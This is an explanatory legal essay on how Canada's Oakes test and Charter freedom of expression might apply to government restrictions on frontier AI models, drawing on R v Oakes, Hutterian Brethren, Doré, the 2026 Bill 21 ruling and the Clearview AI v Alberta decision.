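# Could Canada's Oakes Test Constrain Government Restrictions on Access to Frontier AI Models?

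## What the Oakes test asks of a government

The Oakes test is the method Canadian courts use to decide whether a government may limit a right in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Charter, which took effect in 1982, is the part of Canada's constitution that requires the federal, provincial and territorial governments to respect rights such as freedom of religion and expression, the right to vote, equality and the presumption of innocence. A government may limit one of these rights if it can justify the limit through the steps of the Oakes test. The test is named after the drug case in which the Supreme Court of Canada set out those steps in 1986.

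Governments now restrict access to AI, or propose to, through privacy orders against AI companies, export controls, official review of models before release, and rules on who may use a chatbot. If a Canadian government's restriction limits a Charter right, a court may have to decide whether the limit passes the Oakes test. No court appears to have applied the test yet to a restriction on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Predictions therefore have to rely on analogies to older cases about subjects such as tobacco advertising, Sunday shopping and photographs on driver's licences.

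### David Oakes and the presumption of trafficking

David Oakes was charged with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking. According to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow, he said the drugs were for his own use, to relieve pain from a workplace accident, and that his money came from a workers' compensation cheque he had recently cashed.

Section 8 of the federal Narcotic Control Act made that explanation much harder to rely on. Once the prosecution proved possession, the court had to presume that the accused meant to traffic, unless the accused disproved it on a balance of probabilities. Lawyers call this a reverse onus. Ordinarily an accused goes free if the judge has a reasonable doubt, but under section 8 an accused could raise one about any plan to sell and still be convicted.

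The Charter came into effect the year after the charge, and Oakes's lawyer invoked section 11(d), which protects the presumption of innocence. Two Ontario courts sided with Oakes, for different reasons. The trial court objected to the rule because possession does not rationally point to trafficking, while the Court of Appeal objected because the rule made an accused disprove an essential element of the offence.

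In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), Chief Justice Brian Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada addressed these objections at separate stages. He first considered whether section 8 limited the right, and found that it clearly did because of what it forced an accused to prove. The logic of the inference mattered only afterwards, when the Crown tried to justify the limit. The Court accepted that curbing drug trafficking was important enough to override a right, but it found no rational connection between the means and the aim, because having a small amount of a drug does not mean that a person intends to sell it. The Court declared section 8 "of no force or effect", according to its *Case information* page for the appeal.

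A court today might well reach the same result at a later step of the test. *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the case law on limits, explains that the Supreme Court changed the rational connection step in *R v Laba* (1994). A presumption now passes that step if it is a logical way of pursuing the legislature's aim. Courts consider later in the analysis whether the presumed fact follows from the proved one. Relieving prosecutors of the need to prove intent helps them convict traffickers, so the presumption struck down in *Oakes* would probably pass the step it failed then, but run into difficulty later.

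### What comes before the four steps

Section 1 of the Charter guarantees the listed rights but permits "such reasonable limits prescribed by law as can be demonstrably justified in a free ...". The clause was new in 1982. The Canadian Bill of Rights, an earlier federal statute, and the United States Bill of Rights have no similar clause, but South Africa's constitution has a very similar one.

A challenger must first show that the measure limits a right. If it does not, the government does not have to justify the measure under section 1, however clumsy it is. This is a serious hurdle for AI because it is not obvious that running a model or asking it questions counts as expression under section 2(b), which guarantees freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression.

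Once the challenger has shown that a measure limits a constitutional right, whoever defends the limit, nearly always the government, must justify it. The standard of proof is the civil one, the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. A published summary of *Oakes* uses the stricter-sounding phrase "a very high degree of probability", which is best read as requiring rigour in applying the civil standard when a constitutional right is at stake. The Department of Justice Canada gives the standard simply as the balance of probabilities.

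Because a limit must be "demonstrably" justified, courts still generally expect cogent evidence, and the government must present scientific or social-science evidence where it is available. Where that evidence is inconclusive, or where nobody could have developed any, reason and logic may suffice. The emergency and pandemic cases bear most directly on the hard question of how far a government can rely on reason and logic against a danger it cannot yet measure.

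The limit must also be "prescribed by law," which means it must rest on a legal rule. A statute or regulation qualifies, and the limit may be implied. A government policy can also qualify if it meets conditions that the Supreme Court set in a 2009 case about a Vancouver transit authority. The body must have had authority to make the policy. The policy must set binding rules of general application, which excludes internal guidelines for officials. The public must also be able to find the policy and understand it well enough to adjust their conduct. A provision can fail for vagueness, but this is rare because a court must conclude that it offers no intelligible standard at all.

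This threshold attracts less attention than the steps that follow, but it rules out some of the easiest ways of exerting pressure. The Supreme Court held in 2000, in a case brought by the Little Sisters bookstore, that government action without statutory authority is not prescribed by law. If an official, with no statute to rely on, privately compelled a company to withhold a product, the government could not defend the result under section 1, whatever its reasons. (The company would still have to prove that compulsion took place, and that it limited a Charter right.)

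### The four steps and how they changed

At this stage, a government must show that its objective is pressing and substantial, that the measure is rationally connected to that objective, that it impairs the right minimally, and that its benefits outweigh its harm. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Oakes Test* (2019), failure at any step leaves the infringement unjustified.

Governments seldom lose because their objective is not important enough. The wording of the objective matters more, because courts measure the law against it at every later step. In *RJR-MacDonald Inc v Canada* (1995), a challenge to federal restrictions on tobacco advertising, the Supreme Court insisted on using the aim of the particular measure that limited the right, which may be narrower than the aim of the whole statute. If the aim of an advertising ban is "public health", almost any burden on tobacco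 companies looks connected to it and hardly any milder rule looks sufficient, but if the aim is to stop advertisements from persuading people to smoke, a court can ask which advertisements do that. A government that restricted an AI model in the name of "safety" could likewise expect a court to ask whose safety it was protecting and from what.

The objective must also be the government's real one, and the one it had when it adopted the measure. The emphasis may shift over the years, but a government cannot justify an old law with a new purpose. It also cannot restate the means as the end, for example by claiming that the purpose of a ban is to prohibit the banned activity. Saving money or avoiding administrative trouble has not traditionally been enough on its own, although in 2004 the Court accepted that a fiscal crisis in Newfoundland and Labrador could qualify.

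Rational connection, the step that decided *Oakes*, has become easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has called it "not particularly onerous". The government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further the aim. It does not have to prove that the measure will do so, and the measure does not have to serve the aim in every case to which it applies.

Most of the argument concerns minimal impairment. *Oakes* required a law to impair the right "as little as possible", and a court that took those words literally could strike down almost any law that limits a right, because a judge can usually imagine a slightly less restrictive one. The Court relaxed the requirement within months. Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test*, a short teaching note, describes how *R v Edwards Books* (1986), a case about Sunday shopping, allowed legislatures a reasonable margin instead of holding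 them to a precise line. A measure meets the requirement if it falls within a range of reasonable options.

*RJR-MacDonald* confirmed that a government may choose from a range of reasonable options, but it is also a leading authority for the rule that the government should bring evidence of why it did not choose a less intrusive measure that would have worked equally well. Later courts cite it for both propositions. Consulting the people affected and comparing the laws of other jurisdictions can help show that officials considered alternatives.

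Courts must also decide how effective an alternative has to be before it counts against the government. Governments would nearly always win if the alternative had to achieve the aim as completely as the chosen measure, because the harshest rule is often the most thorough. But if it could achieve much less, judges would end up deciding how much of a public goal to abandon. *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) held that the alternative need not achieve the objective to exactly the same degree as the chosen measure, but must still achieve it "in a real and substantial manner". This standard has no numerical threshold, and much of the argument in any future AI case would probably be over whether an alternative meets it.

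The final balancing step has also changed. The 1986 version weighed the harm a measure did against the importance of its objective, so a more harmful measure needed a more important objective. Under that formula, a law with a very important objective might survive even if it did little to advance it. *Dagenais v Canadian Broadcasting Corporation* (1994), which arose from a court order keeping a television drama off the air, added a comparison between the harm and the good that the measure actually does. The Supreme Court later described the inquiry as being about the law's practical impact.

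Still, the last step has rarely decided a case alone. The Department of Justice Canada wrote at the end of 2024 that the Supreme Court had only once found that a measure passed every earlier step but failed this one, in *R v KRJ*, a 2016 criminal case. A challenger who has lost on minimal impairment therefore has little precedent to rely on, although the Court has repeatedly said that the balancing is a real test and the only one that takes full account of how badly the measure hurts people.

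At all four steps, courts may show some deference to a government's judgement on facts or policy. They defer more where a legislature has had to weigh conflicting social-science evidence, protect vulnerable groups or build a complex regulatory scheme for a difficult social problem. They defer less in criminal cases, where the state is the sole opponent of the person whose right it has limited. Regulatory offences fall in between. Most imaginable rules on AI would look like complex regulation, and a government would argue for deference on that basis. Deference would make the limit easier to justify, but the government would still have to justify it.

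In the federal guide, the department that has to defend laws in court advises officials to gather evidence for a limit while they are still making the policy, and to keep monitoring its effects afterwards. Useful evidence includes parliamentary debates, committee reports, the impact statements that accompany federal regulations, expert testimony and empirical studies. The department adds that the evidence should be in a form the government can make public, which is hard to do when the real grounds for a restriction are classified assessments or a company's confidential test results.

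### A photograph on a driver's licence

In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada applied every step of the Oakes test to a small rule and split four to three.

Alberta had put photographs on driver's licences since 1974 but exempted people who objected on religious grounds. In 2003 it ended the exemption and began placing every licence holder's photograph in a facial recognition data bank. About 450 licences then had no photograph, and 56 percent of them belonged to members of Hutterite colonies, rural religious communities that share property and labour. Members of the Wilson Colony believed that the Second Commandment forbade them to have their pictures willingly taken. They said the colony could not do business or look after its members without drivers. The province offered to let them carry the photograph in a sealed envelope, or to keep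 it only in the data bank. The colony refused because both options still required taking a photograph, and proposed a licence with no photograph, marked "Not to be used for identification purposes".

Everyone accepted that the rule limited freedom of religion, and a regulation counts as law. The parties first disagreed about the rule's objective. The majority in Alberta's Court of Appeal had confined it to traffic safety because the regulation came under the Traffic Safety Act. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the Supreme Court majority, allowed the province the wider aim of protecting the integrity of the licensing system in a way that minimised identity theft.

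With the aim worded that way, the photo requirement was rationally connected to it. The data bank's software compared each applicant with the photograph already on file for that licence, and then with everybody else's photographs to catch anyone seeking a second licence under another name. Neither check worked for a licence without a photograph. The colony's proposal also failed at minimal impairment for this reason, because the majority did not count an option that would significantly compromise the aim as a true alternative. In the final balancing, McLachlin weighed the system's security against the burden on the colony, which might have to hire drivers. The majority did not think this burden deprived members of a meaningful choice about their religion.

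Justice Rosalie Abella, in dissent, noted that the province's exemption had lasted 29 years without evidence of any harm to the system. More than 700,000 Albertans held no licence and so were missing from the data bank anyway. In her view, adding around 250 Hutterites would do almost nothing to reduce identity theft, while the rule threatened the self-sufficiency on which the colony's religious life depended.

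The importance of the 700,000 people without licences depends on the wording of Alberta's aim. If the province was trying to reduce identity theft in general, the figure is close to decisive. The majority answered that the province was protecting its licensing system, which makes the figure nearly irrelevant because people without licences are outside that system.

In dissent, Justice Louis LeBel objected to treating the government's stated aim as fixed and then rejecting every alternative that fell short of it. He thought that an alternative might be legitimate even if it achieved somewhat less, and that judges should consider the aim, the means and the alternatives together. A challenger to an AI restriction would have good reason to borrow from this approach, but the majority did not adopt it. Ginn (2015), in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, noted that the majority placed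 significant emphasis on a step that courts had largely ignored until then, and suggested that it played down harms that a law causes incidentally while pursuing a broader social goal. Most people affected by an AI restriction would suffer this kind of incidental harm.

### Decisions by individual officials

The Alberta rule applied to every driver. In many other government restrictions, an official or agency uses discretion granted by a statute to make a decision about one person or company. Courts once applied the Oakes test to such decisions too. Since *Doré v Barreau du Québec* (2012), a case about the discipline of a lawyer, they have used a different framework.

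Under *Doré*, a court first asks whether an official's decision limits Charter protections. These include the values underlying Charter rights, so a decision can face this scrutiny even if it infringes no right. The court then asks whether the decision proportionately balances those protections against the statute's objectives, given the facts before the official. The Department of Justice Canada compares this second question to minimal impairment and final balancing.

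The main difference is how much the court defers to the government. When a court applies the Oakes test to a statute, the government must convince the judges that the limit is justified. A court reviewing an official's decision under *Doré* asks whether the official struck a reasonable balance, and accepts that more than one outcome may be reasonable. The decision could therefore stand even if the judges would have struck a different balance.

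A 2024 Supreme Court ruling about teachers in York Region, Ontario, checks this in two ways. Courts decide for themselves whether a Charter right arises and how far it extends, with no deference to the decision-maker. The decision must also acknowledge and analyse the right, so an official who never noticed it is in a weak position. The Court has also said that *Doré* is "robust" and works the same "justificatory muscles" as *Oakes*. But a standard that tolerates several answers may not protect a right as firmly as one that requires the government to prove its case. In practice, a challenger can often argue that the statute is itself an unjustified limit and, if it is not, that the official used it disproportionately.

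### Remedies and the notwithstanding clause

Under section 52 of the Constitution Act, 1982, a law that limits a right without justification has no force to the extent that it is inconsistent with the constitution. The trial judge's ruling in the Alberta case, which the Supreme Court later reversed, would have struck down only the amendment that removed the religious exemption and left the photo requirement in place for most drivers. Courts sometimes delay the effect of a declaration of invalidity to give the legislature time to write a replacement.

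If a law is constitutional but an official acting under it infringes someone's rights, section 24(1) of the Charter lets a court grant that person any remedy it considers appropriate and just. When a challenge under *Doré* succeeds, the court usually sets the decision aside and often requires the official to decide again, so a company that won might gain only a reconsideration.

A legislature can avoid most of this. Section 33, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial or territorial legislature declare in a statute that the statute will operate despite section 2 or sections 7 to 15 of the Charter. Those sections cover freedom of expression, legal rights and equality, but not democratic rights such as the right to vote. The declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it repeatedly. Only a legislature can use the clause, so a minister, cabinet or regulator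 whose order limits expression would need a statute that already contains the declaration.

Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, counts only a handful of uses of the notwithstanding clause between the late 1980s and 2018, followed by a marked rise as Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan applied it to laws on subjects from education workers' strikes to pupils' pronouns. The best-known use is in Quebec's Bill 21 of 2019, which bars certain public-sector workers from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec included the clause from the start, before any court had ruled on the law.

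The Supreme Court decided the challenge to Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. According to the court staff's summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of the seven judges who sat held that Quebec had validly used its override power under section 33. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner's central point that a valid override does not depend on a pressing and substantial objective, an earlier court ruling or any other substantive justification. A legislature that uses the override therefore does not have to pass even the first step of the Oakes test. The judges agreed more on the result than on the reasoning, and Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on a Canadian public law blog, counts only a narrow majority against reading implied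 limits into section 33.

The judges did strike down one part of Bill 21, its ban on members of Quebec's legislature covering their faces while performing their functions. All seven found that the ban infringed section 3 of the Charter, which protects democratic rights and which the notwithstanding clause cannot override.

It remains unsettled whether a court may say that a law violates the Charter when the clause keeps that law in force. Such a declaration would not stop the law from operating, so its value would be political. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that it could inform citizens how their representatives had chosen to override rights, which matters when those representatives seek re-election. Four of the seven judges said that courts have this power, and Mach reports the point as settled. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, also treats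 it as the majority view, and welcomes it while sharply criticising the rest of the ruling.

Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, is not convinced that what the four judges said about declarations is binding. Only three of them would have issued a declaration, and the judgment lists them as dissenting in part. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, would have struck down the law on another ground, so she did not need one. On Hartery's reading, only one judge, Nicholas Kasirer, squarely faced the question. The doubt has some basis, since what judges say about a point they did not have to decide carries less weight in later cases.

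The Supreme Court may answer this question soon. In March 2027 it is scheduled to hear an appeal about Saskatchewan's law on pupils' pronouns, in which the power to make declarations is almost the only issue. Hartery expects nine judges to sit, three of whom have not yet given a view. Martin is due to leave the court on 30 November 2026, and the remaining judges who have taken a position are split three to three.

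## Clearview AI v Alberta: whether AI services and their users are protected

Of the Charter rights, a restriction on AI would most likely limit freedom of expression under section 2(b). The claimant might be a developer, a business that has built a product on another company's model, or a chatbot user. The closest Canadian ruling to such a claim is an Alberta judge's May 2025 decision in a case about Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to the police.

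### What counts as expression

The Supreme Court set out the basic test for expression in *Irwin Toy Ltd v Quebec* (1989), in which a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at children under thirteen. Expression is any activity that conveys or attempts to convey meaning. This definition is broad. Parking a car normally expresses nothing, but the judges said it would be expression if an unmarried person protested by parking in a space meant for the spouses of government employees.

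Courts now apply the test in three parts, as Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(b)* explains. They ask whether the activity has expressive content, whether its method or location removes the protection, and whether the government's measure restricts it in purpose or effect. Offensive or false content is still protected at this stage, including hate speech and pornography, but violence and threats of violence are not. A chatbot's explanation of how to make a weapon would probably be protected too, because explaining violence is different from committing it. A government that suppressed the explanation would then have to justify doing so under section 1.

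On the third part, a challenger wins easily if the government's purpose was to restrict the content of expression or to control access to a message. If the government had some other purpose, the challenger must show that the measure restricts expression, and that this expression serves democratic participation, the search for truth or individual self-fulfilment. Under *Irwin Toy*, a rule against handing out pamphlets targets expression even if officials say they only want clean streets, but a rule against littering does not. The Department of Justice Canada says the Supreme Court no longer applies the requirement about values very strictly, and tends to find a restriction easily.

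The pamphlet example is relevant to AI because officials may fear either what a model tells people or what it does. A government that blocked a model for explaining how to culture a dangerous virus would be controlling access to information. If it blocked a model because the model can break into computers by itself, the government could argue that its purpose was to prevent break-ins, regardless of what text the model produced. Governments will often have both motives, and a court would have to decide which one the evidence supports.

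### Listeners and companies

In *Ford v Quebec* (1988), several businesses challenged a Quebec law that required commercial signs and firm names to be in French only. The province argued that section 2(b)'s guarantee of free expression did not cover commercial speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because commercial expression helps the people who receive it make informed economic choices. Section 2(b) therefore protects listeners as well as speakers.

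Later cases extended the protection to everyone from the maker of a work to its supplier, distributor, retailer, and reader or viewer. In the *Little Sisters* bookstore case, the Court held that the protection also covers imported books and pictures. A Canadian who wanted to use a model made abroad could rely on both points, and would not need the foreign developer to join the lawsuit.

Companies can claim the right too. Section 2 gives its freedoms to "everyone", and Irwin Toy and the tobacco manufacturer RJR-MacDonald both brought their challenges as corporations. A company can also object when a government forces it to speak. The Department of Justice Canada notes that even a duty to file information and reports may restrict expression if failing to file is punishable by a fine or imprisonment. A statute requiring AI developers to report safety incidents might therefore limit the section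 2(b) right, although a government should be able to justify that limit fairly easily.

The Charter does not apply to a private company acting on its own initiative. If a developer suspends a user's account, or leaves Canada because operating there isn't worth the legal trouble, there is no government measure to challenge.

### Clearview's database and the commissioner's order

Clearview AI is an American company whose software copies, or "scrapes", pictures of faces from public websites and social media. It has collected billions of them. The software converts each face into a biometric array, a set of measurements that a computer can compare with others. A police officer with a photograph of a stranger can then search for other pictures of the same person.

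According to Canadian Lawyer's case summary, *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Clearview had given trial accounts to the Calgary and Edmonton police and to the RCMP, the federal police force. The privacy commissioners of Alberta, British Columbia, Quebec and Canada investigated together and reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken each jurisdiction's privacy laws. In December 2021, Alberta's commissioner ordered Clearview to stop offering its service in the province, to stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial arrays of people there, and to delete those it already held.

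The order rested on Alberta's Personal Information Protection Act, which requires an organisation that collects personal information to have both the person's consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Consent is unnecessary if the information is publicly available, but a regulation required such information to come from a "publication", such as a magazine, book or newspaper. The commissioner concluded that social media posts did not qualify.

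Clearview asked the Court of King's Bench of Alberta to quash the order. According to Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, Clearview disputed the commissioner's jurisdiction, her reading of the regulation and her finding about the company's purpose. It also argued that, if her reading was correct, the regulation violated the company's freedom of expression.

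Justice Colin Feasby ruled against Clearview on jurisdiction. The company had marketed its service to Alberta police and collected Albertans' data, which gave it a "real and substantial connection" to the province. He also found the commissioner's reading of the regulation reasonable, so he had to decide the Charter argument.

### How copying photographs became expression

A bot that copies photographs conveys nothing to anyone. Torys (2025), a law firm's bulletin on the ruling, reports that the judge did not regard scraping by a bot as expressive in itself. Clearview argued, however, that it used the scraped images for a service that gave information to its customers.

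Feasby accepted this answer by building on *R v Sharpe* (2001), a criminal case about possessing child pornography. The Supreme Court held in that case that section 2(b) covers possessing expressive material, because what people read and keep shapes what they think and say. Feasby regarded protection for gathering information as a logical extension of that holding. He held that section 2(b) may protect scraping when it is "part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Privacy, Internet scraping and Canadian privacy law*). He then found that the consent rule limited "Clearview's freedom of expression", even though Clearview is an American corporation.

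This reasoning is brief, given how much it matters to AI companies. *Sharpe* was about what an individual is allowed to keep at home, and Feasby applied its principle to a company collecting billions of pictures of strangers. He also used the cautious word "may". A later judge could accept the principle and still find that a particular kind of data collection is too remote from anything people read or see.

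### Why the consent rule failed

Clearview conceded that the consent rule had a pressing and substantial objective, giving people some control over their personal information, and that requiring consent was rationally connected to that objective. It had little choice, because the Supreme Court had already accepted both points about the same statute in *UFCW Local 401* (2013), in which a union filmed people crossing its picket line at an Edmonton casino. The union won at a later step of the Oakes test because the Act made no allowance for expression in a labour dispute.

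The argument in *Clearview* was therefore about minimal impairment, and it depended on how the rule affected Google, which was not a party to the case. Feasby found as a fact that Google and similar search engines collect, use and disclose personal information that people have put on the internet. He and the commissioner both read the rule to mean that a search engine could not index pictures of people in Alberta without each person's consent. Most people think search engines are useful, and Albertans use them to find things to read and to express themselves.

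The commissioner replied that website operators can opt out of Google's index, whereas Clearview gives nobody that choice. Feasby agreed that this distinguished the two companies, but it did not justify the regulation, which applied to both in the same way. The exception for public information depended on where the information came from, regardless of what the organisation meant to do with it. Feasby concluded that the rule was overbroad because it restricted valuable expression without good reason. He wrote that people who post a picture without using privacy settings expect search engines to find it, and sometimes post it for that reason.

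He reached the same result in the final balancing. Consent gives people control over their information, which supports their autonomy and dignity. But he said the Act had "both a belt and suspenders", meaning that the requirement of a reasonable purpose would still protect people if the consent rule were narrower. He therefore weighed only the benefit of this particular restriction, and found that the harm to search engines and their users was greater. He stressed that he was comparing effects on the public at large, not on Clearview.

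This part of the ruling could help AI developers. A company whose own case was unsympathetic persuaded a judge to strike down a rule because of how it affected others. Challengers to an AI restriction could likewise point to students, translators and small businesses who would lose access to a model because officials fear a few criminals might misuse it. The belt-and-suspenders argument could also help them, because a government that already requires safeguards against misuse would have to show how much a further restriction adds.

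Clearview and Google are separate services with separate purposes, so Alberta could have written an exception for one without helping the other. But the same frontier model may help one customer find a flaw in her own software and another attack a hospital. A government could argue that no wording separates the two uses, so restricting the whole model is the only effective measure. A challenger would then have to identify a narrower measure that works, such as identity checks on customers or filters on the most dangerous requests.

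Feasby's remedy was narrow. He struck ten words from the regulation, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", and left "publication" with its ordinary meaning, which he took to be something a person has intentionally made public. That now includes pictures people post without privacy settings, which can be collected without consent. In *UFCW Local 401*, by contrast, the Supreme Court declared the entire Act invalid and gave the legislature a year to fix it. Some accounts of *Clearview*, including MLex's *Clearview AI loses challenge to Alberta's privacy regulatory regime* (2025), describe sections of the Act itself as unconstitutional, but Feasby removed words only from the regulation. He pointed out that the government could easily amend a regulation if it disliked the result.

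### Why Clearview lost anyway

Feasby left the commissioner's order in place. Clearview no longer needed consent for pictures that people had posted openly, but it still needed a reasonable purpose, and the commissioner had found that it did not have one. Feasby held that her conclusion "stands on its own", regardless of his ruling on consent. He agreed with her that the company was conducting mass surveillance, that its service could misidentify people, and that it harmed the privacy of people not suspected of a crime.

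Clearview also argued that it could not obey the order because it had no way to separate Albertans' images from the rest of its global database. In Canadian Lawyer's words, this was "a problem of its own making". The judge thought the order was clear enough to enforce, and required Clearview to report within 50 days on its compliance, including on steps like those it had agreed to in an earlier Illinois settlement.

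An AI developer might similarly tell a court that it cannot identify which of its users are in Canada, or that it cannot remove one person's data from a model already trained on it. A court that followed Feasby would ask whether the difficulty came from the technology or from the company's design choices. The developer's position on training data could be stronger than Clearview's, because an engineer can delete a photograph from a database but cannot simply find and delete one document's influence among a model's billions of parameters. However, Feasby was addressing compliance with an order he had already upheld. He did not decide how technical difficulty should count when a court looks for less restrictive measures under the Oakes test.

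### The appeal and the reform of Alberta's law

A single Alberta trial judge decided *Clearview*, and his ruling may not be final. OIPC Alberta, the province's privacy regulator, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026 in its *Judicial Reviews* record. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have published a judgment by early December.

Courts in other provinces have not settled the question either. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order against Clearview in 2024 without addressing the Charter, according to Torys. The British Columbia Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal on 18 February 2026, as DWW's *Clearview AI breached BC privacy law, appeal court holds* reports. A Quebec court had dealt with Clearview's request to keep some material confidential, but DWW's *Scraping the Surface* found no decision on Quebec's order against the company.

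Alberta's government could make the appeal less important by rewriting the rule. The Government of Alberta's *Personal Information Protection Act engagement*, a public consultation web page, describes a survey that closed in February 2026 and results still under review. In its legislative plans for the autumn, the province promised "stronger safeguards" for personal information. But the bill it announced on 23 November deals mainly with voter lists and policing, and the Government of Alberta's *Protecting personal information and public safety* (2026) mentions no change to the private-sector privacy law. The regulation therefore seems to remain in force as Feasby left it.

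### The user's prompt and the answer

If a government blocked a chatbot, the easiest thing for a user to show would be that the prompt is expression, because a person writes it, usually in ordinary language, and it has meaning. Courts do not require anyone to receive or understand an expression before section 2(b) protects it, which would answer a objection the government might raise that only a machine receives the prompt. In *Sharpe*, the Supreme Court considered private writing important enough to justify an exception even to the law against child pornography, for written or drawn material that one person makes and keeps for personal use alone.

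Some prompts, such as a request to alphabetize a list, seem more like pressing a button than expressing a belief. But judges would probably not sort prompts one by one when a restriction prevents people from sending any.

The prompt alone may be a weak basis for a Charter claim, because a blocked user can still type the same question into another program or write it in a notebook. The user loses the answer, and it is less clear who, if anyone, is expressing something in it. A model is not a rights-holder under existing Charter law, and the developer did not write the particular answer and may never have imagined it. A government could therefore argue that nobody is speaking, so the user is not a listener in the sense of *Ford*.

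*Irwin Toy* protects activity that conveys meaning as well as activity that attempts to, so a user can reply that an AI model's answer qualifies because it conveys meaning to its reader, whether or not anyone intended those exact words. The user is also often the speaker. Someone who asks a model to improve a letter to a member of Parliament, then signs and sends it, is using the model as people once used a secretary or a thesaurus. Taking away that help may restrict the person's own expression.

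*Clearview* also supports protecting users of AI services. Although nobody at Google composes a page of search results, Feasby called the operation of search engines "valuable expressive activity" and gave great weight to the public's use of them. But search engines mostly lead to pages that people have written, while a chatbot produces new text, so a judge could accept *Clearview* and still hold that text with no human author is outside section 2(b).

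That would be a hard line to defend for long. If the section protects the search for truth, a reader who learns how a tax credit works has gained the same thing from a web page as from a chatbot's accurate paraphrase of it. (If the paraphrase is wrong, the user is worse off, but section 2(b) covers false statements too.)

### The developer's training choices and the model's weights

Developers would rely on *Clearview* mostly to defend how they collect training data. They scrape text and images much as Clearview scraped faces, and they use them to build systems that give people information. According to another law firm's bulletin, BLG (2025), the ruling suggests that the Charter may protect automated processes such as AI training. Sookman similarly concludes that companies could collect openly posted personal information for training under privacy law if people would regard the purpose as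 reasonable. That is a serious condition, since Clearview failed to meet it.

Besides collecting data, a developer trains a model by adjusting how it responds, including what it declines to discuss and how it handles political disputes. These choices resemble a newspaper's editorial policy. If a government required models to give an approved account of a referendum, a developer could complain of compelled expression, and users could complain that the government was controlling what they read. A government would reply that an editor approves each article before it appears, whereas a developer influences millions of answers without seeing them. But that difference would probably matter less here, because the government's purpose would plainly be to control content.

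Other rules about training, such as requirements to guard computers against theft or test a model for dangerous abilities, do not tell the developer what to express. Such a rule could still limit expression through its effects if it kept the finished model from the public, but the challenge would then be to the delay or refusal itself.

Whether model weights count as expression is a harder question. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Nobody can read a file of weights like a book. A government would compare weights to products that courts have found not to be expression, such as cigarettes or the yellow colouring of margarine.

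A developer could reply that publishing weights conveys information to other researchers, who can examine, test and change the model. It could also adapt Clearview's argument. Even if the file itself expresses nothing, running it is part of a process that ends with somebody reading an answer, and a ban on downloading the file would prevent all those answers.

This second argument has no obvious limit. Computer chips and electricity are also part of the process, and few judges would want to treat a shortage of electrical transformers as a freedom of expression case. A court might protect publication of the weights but not the equipment, because the weights contain what the model has learned and the equipment is interchangeable. That limit is plausible, but no Canadian authority requires it. American judges have faced a similar problem with computer code, and Canadian courts may consult their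 rulings but need not follow them.

In *Sharpe*, the Court protected the possession of expressive material because of its connection with thought. A person who has a model's weights and runs them in private on a home computer could argue that taking them away interferes with private reading and writing. A customer who uses a model through a company's website cannot claim possession and would have to rely on the right to receive the answers.

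### Whether a model is just a commercial service

A government's lawyers would probably try to end the case early by describing a frontier model as a business service. Companies sell access to it by subscription, and customers use it to write software, keep accounts and run other programs. If they lose money or time because of a restriction, the loss is economic, and the Charter contains no general right to property or to do business. The Ontario Court of Appeal gave this argument some support in *Rosen*, where it held that the physical sale of cigarettes is not expression.

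The comparison with cigarettes is weak for a system that mostly produces language. People also pay for newspapers and cinema tickets, but that does not make either an ordinary commodity. The Supreme Court has even treated noise from a loudspeaker inside a club, played to people on the street, as expression. Calling the model a tool does not help much either, because a printing press is also a tool, and a law that took presses away from printers would restrict what they could publish.

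The description fits better when a model takes actions rather than producing text. A model may operate a customer's computer, move money or change the settings of a power plant, and a rule against letting it do those things would regulate conduct, as a rule for human operators would. The customer's instructions might be expressive, but they would not make the act itself expression, just as a burglar's instructions to an accomplice do not make the burglary expression. A carefully drafted restriction on what models may do could therefore barely engage section 2(b), while a rule that closed the whole service would also stop people from asking questions and reading answers.

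Under current case law, a court would more likely than not find that a general ban on a conversational model limits section 2(b), because the threshold is low and courts usually prefer to decide expression cases at the justification stage. The service's commercial character would then make the limit easier to justify. Canadian courts give the most protection to political speech and less to expression that has little to do with the values behind the right, such as the marketing of a harmful product.

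A chatbot is difficult to place on that scale because people use the same service for advertising copy, homework and arguments about elections. In *Clearview*, Feasby declined to start by assuming that commercial expression has low value, though he thought its nature would often make proportionate regulation appropriate. The Department of Justice Canada notes that a limit is harder to defend when it restricts expression with artistic, scientific or educational purposes. A total ban on a general-purpose model would restrict a great deal of such expression.

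### Freedom from interference and claims on the government

Another objection applies even if prompts and answers are expression. Section 2(b) mainly bars governments from interfering with expression, and seldom requires them to provide the means for it. The Supreme Court said in *Haig v Canada* (1993) that the freedom "prohibits gags, but does not compel the distribution of megaphones". On this view, nobody has a constitutional right to the most powerful AI model, just as nobody has one to a television programme.

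Two later cases show how strict the Court can be. In *Baier v Alberta* (2007), school employees challenged a law that stopped them from serving as school board trustees. They lost because the position of trustee existed only under a statute, so in substance they were asking the government for a platform. In *Toronto (City) v Ontario* (2021), the province had cut the number of Toronto wards from 47 to 25 in the middle of an election campaign. Candidates who had been campaigning for months argued that this disrupted their expression. A narrow majority treated their claim too as one for a platform and rejected it.

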